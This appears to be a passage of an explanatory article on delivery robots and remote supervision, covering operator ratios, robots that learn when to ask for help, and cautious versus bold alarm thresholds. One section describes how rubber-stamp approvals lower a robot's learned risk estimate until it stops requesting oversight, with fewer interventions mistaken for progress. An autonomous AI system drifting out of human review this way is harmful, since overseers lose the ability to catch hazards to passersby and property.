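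Other companies report smaller ratios. SupplyChainBrain's *Why ‘Self-Driving’ Vehicles Will Still Need a Human Minder* (2022) reports one supervisor for every four Serve robots, with hopes of reaching hundreds per supervisor. Baemin once assigned two operators, one remote and one on site, to each robot in a South Korean park, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now Baemin Robots Deliver Even in Parks*. Rojas's *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (2026) reports that one Baemin operator in Seoul now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the commercial service began. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original figure.

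The 99.2 percent in Rojas's title is the share of distance that Baemin's robots traveled without human help. It is a strong result, but it can leave out most of the time lost to needless stops, because a robot covers no distance while it waits for an operator.

Answering a vehicle's call for help is also easier than watching for trouble. Jing Feng, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, says that remote operators monitor two vehicles very well but do much worse with four (NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026)). Operators get bored when nothing happens and overloaded when two vehicles need them at once. Feng and her colleagues propose giving operators more information before a vehicle asks for help, so that operators can anticipate problems, but have not tested the idea yet.

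A supervisor with 100 vans can realistically only respond to calls from the vans. BCCCI's *Driverless vehicles pave way for smart logistics* reports that some Chinese vans let staff take over from a smartphone. Nobody can watch 100 video feeds on a phone, so if a van's detector misses a hazard, the supervisor will probably miss it too.

### Robots that learn when to ask

A robot can make fewer needless calls for help by learning which situations require it. In 2020, Connor Basich and colleagues described a design that does this, called a competence-aware system. The robot has several levels of autonomy, from asking permission before it acts to driving unsupervised, and chooses among them based on how people responded in similar situations.

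A simple version keeps a count for each street crossing. If an operator had to correct the robot *k* times in *n* crossings, the robot estimates its chance of needing help next time as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If a robot has been corrected on three of eight trips over one crossing, the estimated chance of a mistake there is 40 percent. At another crossing, where it has made 98 trips without a correction, the estimate is 1 percent. If a mistake loses 50 points and a call for help loses 5, the robot should call whenever the estimate is above 10 percent, so it would call at the first crossing and drive itself across the second.

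*Robots That Ask for Help*, a 2023 paper, uses conformal prediction for the same purpose. A language model proposes several possible actions, and the software keeps enough of them to include a correct one with a chosen probability, such as 85 percent. The robot takes the action if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several. This works well for ambiguous instructions, but an operator choosing from the robot's options may not notice that all of them lead through wet concrete.

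These systems depend on operators checking each call carefully, but frequent false alarms encourage them to approve without looking. At the rates above, an operator who approves every call this way will be right 98 percent of the time. It also saves time, and the few mistakes may never be noticed. Even an operator who looks can approve the wrong path, as Coco's operator did at the Chicago bus shelter.

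Careless approvals make the robot underestimate risk. If an operator lets a robot cross 48 doubtful surfaces and records no problems, the robot's estimate of the risk falls to 2 percent and it stops requesting approval, even though it may have ruined a wet slab on one of those crossings. The company would see fewer interventions and could mistake this for progress.

According to Rojas, Serve announced in December 2026 that its new driving model had cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50 percent in difficult, crowded places. These results may well reflect better driving, but a robot that never asked for help would have no such interventions, so the company would also need to show that harm to other people hadn't increased.

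Airports face a similar problem because baggage screeners see very few real weapons. The screening software sometimes inserts a false image of a weapon to check that they are paying attention. A delivery company could test its operators the same way with recorded hazards, as long as the test calls didn't delay real ones. It could also have operators name what is in front of the robot before approving its path, which takes longer than pressing a button but forces them to look.

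### A cautious threshold or a bold one

The main argument for caution is that a needless stop only delays the company and perhaps briefly inconveniences passersby, while a missed hazard can ruin somebody's property or cause an injury that can't be undone. A company also knows least about a city when it first arrives, but it can learn from each alarm and relax its threshold for stopping later.

Caution makes particular sense for software that still drives badly. In *SidewalkBench* (2026), a set of simulated sidewalk tests, nearly all the navigation models had trouble with gestures and complex pedestrian behavior, and the best model failed 0.68 times per 100 meters on long routes, or about once every 150 meters. If a detector caught most of that model's failures and raised a false alarm only once in 20 kilometers, about 99 percent of its alarms would be real. As the driving improves, real alarms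 become rarer, so a larger share of the stops are needless.

The argument for stopping less readily is that needless stops also harm people and too many alarms can make the whole system less safe. The following comparison uses 100 vans that each drive 37 kilometers a day and together meet 3.7 unlisted hazards. The figures for each threshold are invented.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the detector catches | 99% | 80% |
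| Distance between false alarms | 5 km | 200 km |
| False calls per day | 740 | 19 |
| Share of calls the operator examines properly | One third | All |
| Hazards avoided per day | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The bold threshold prevents more than twice as much harm here, even though its detector is less sensitive, because the operator has time to examine the calls. With enough operators to examine every call, the cautious threshold would prevent more harm (3.7) than the bold one. But that would take about three times as many operators, and the vans would still make 740 needless stops a day.

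A company can avoid much of this conflict by using two thresholds. A mild alarm would make the robot slow down and check again without calling anyone, and only a strong or persistent alarm would make it stop and call. Slowing down does little harm on most streets, so the first threshold can be set to trigger easily and the second only rarely. But on a railroad crossing, the robot should ignore a mild alarm.

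Outsiders can't tell where companies have set their thresholds. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that the public record doesn't show how often Serve's robots need remote help on ordinary deliveries. A city could ask for that rate as a condition of its permit, along with the share of calls that were needless and the average time a robot waited for an answer.
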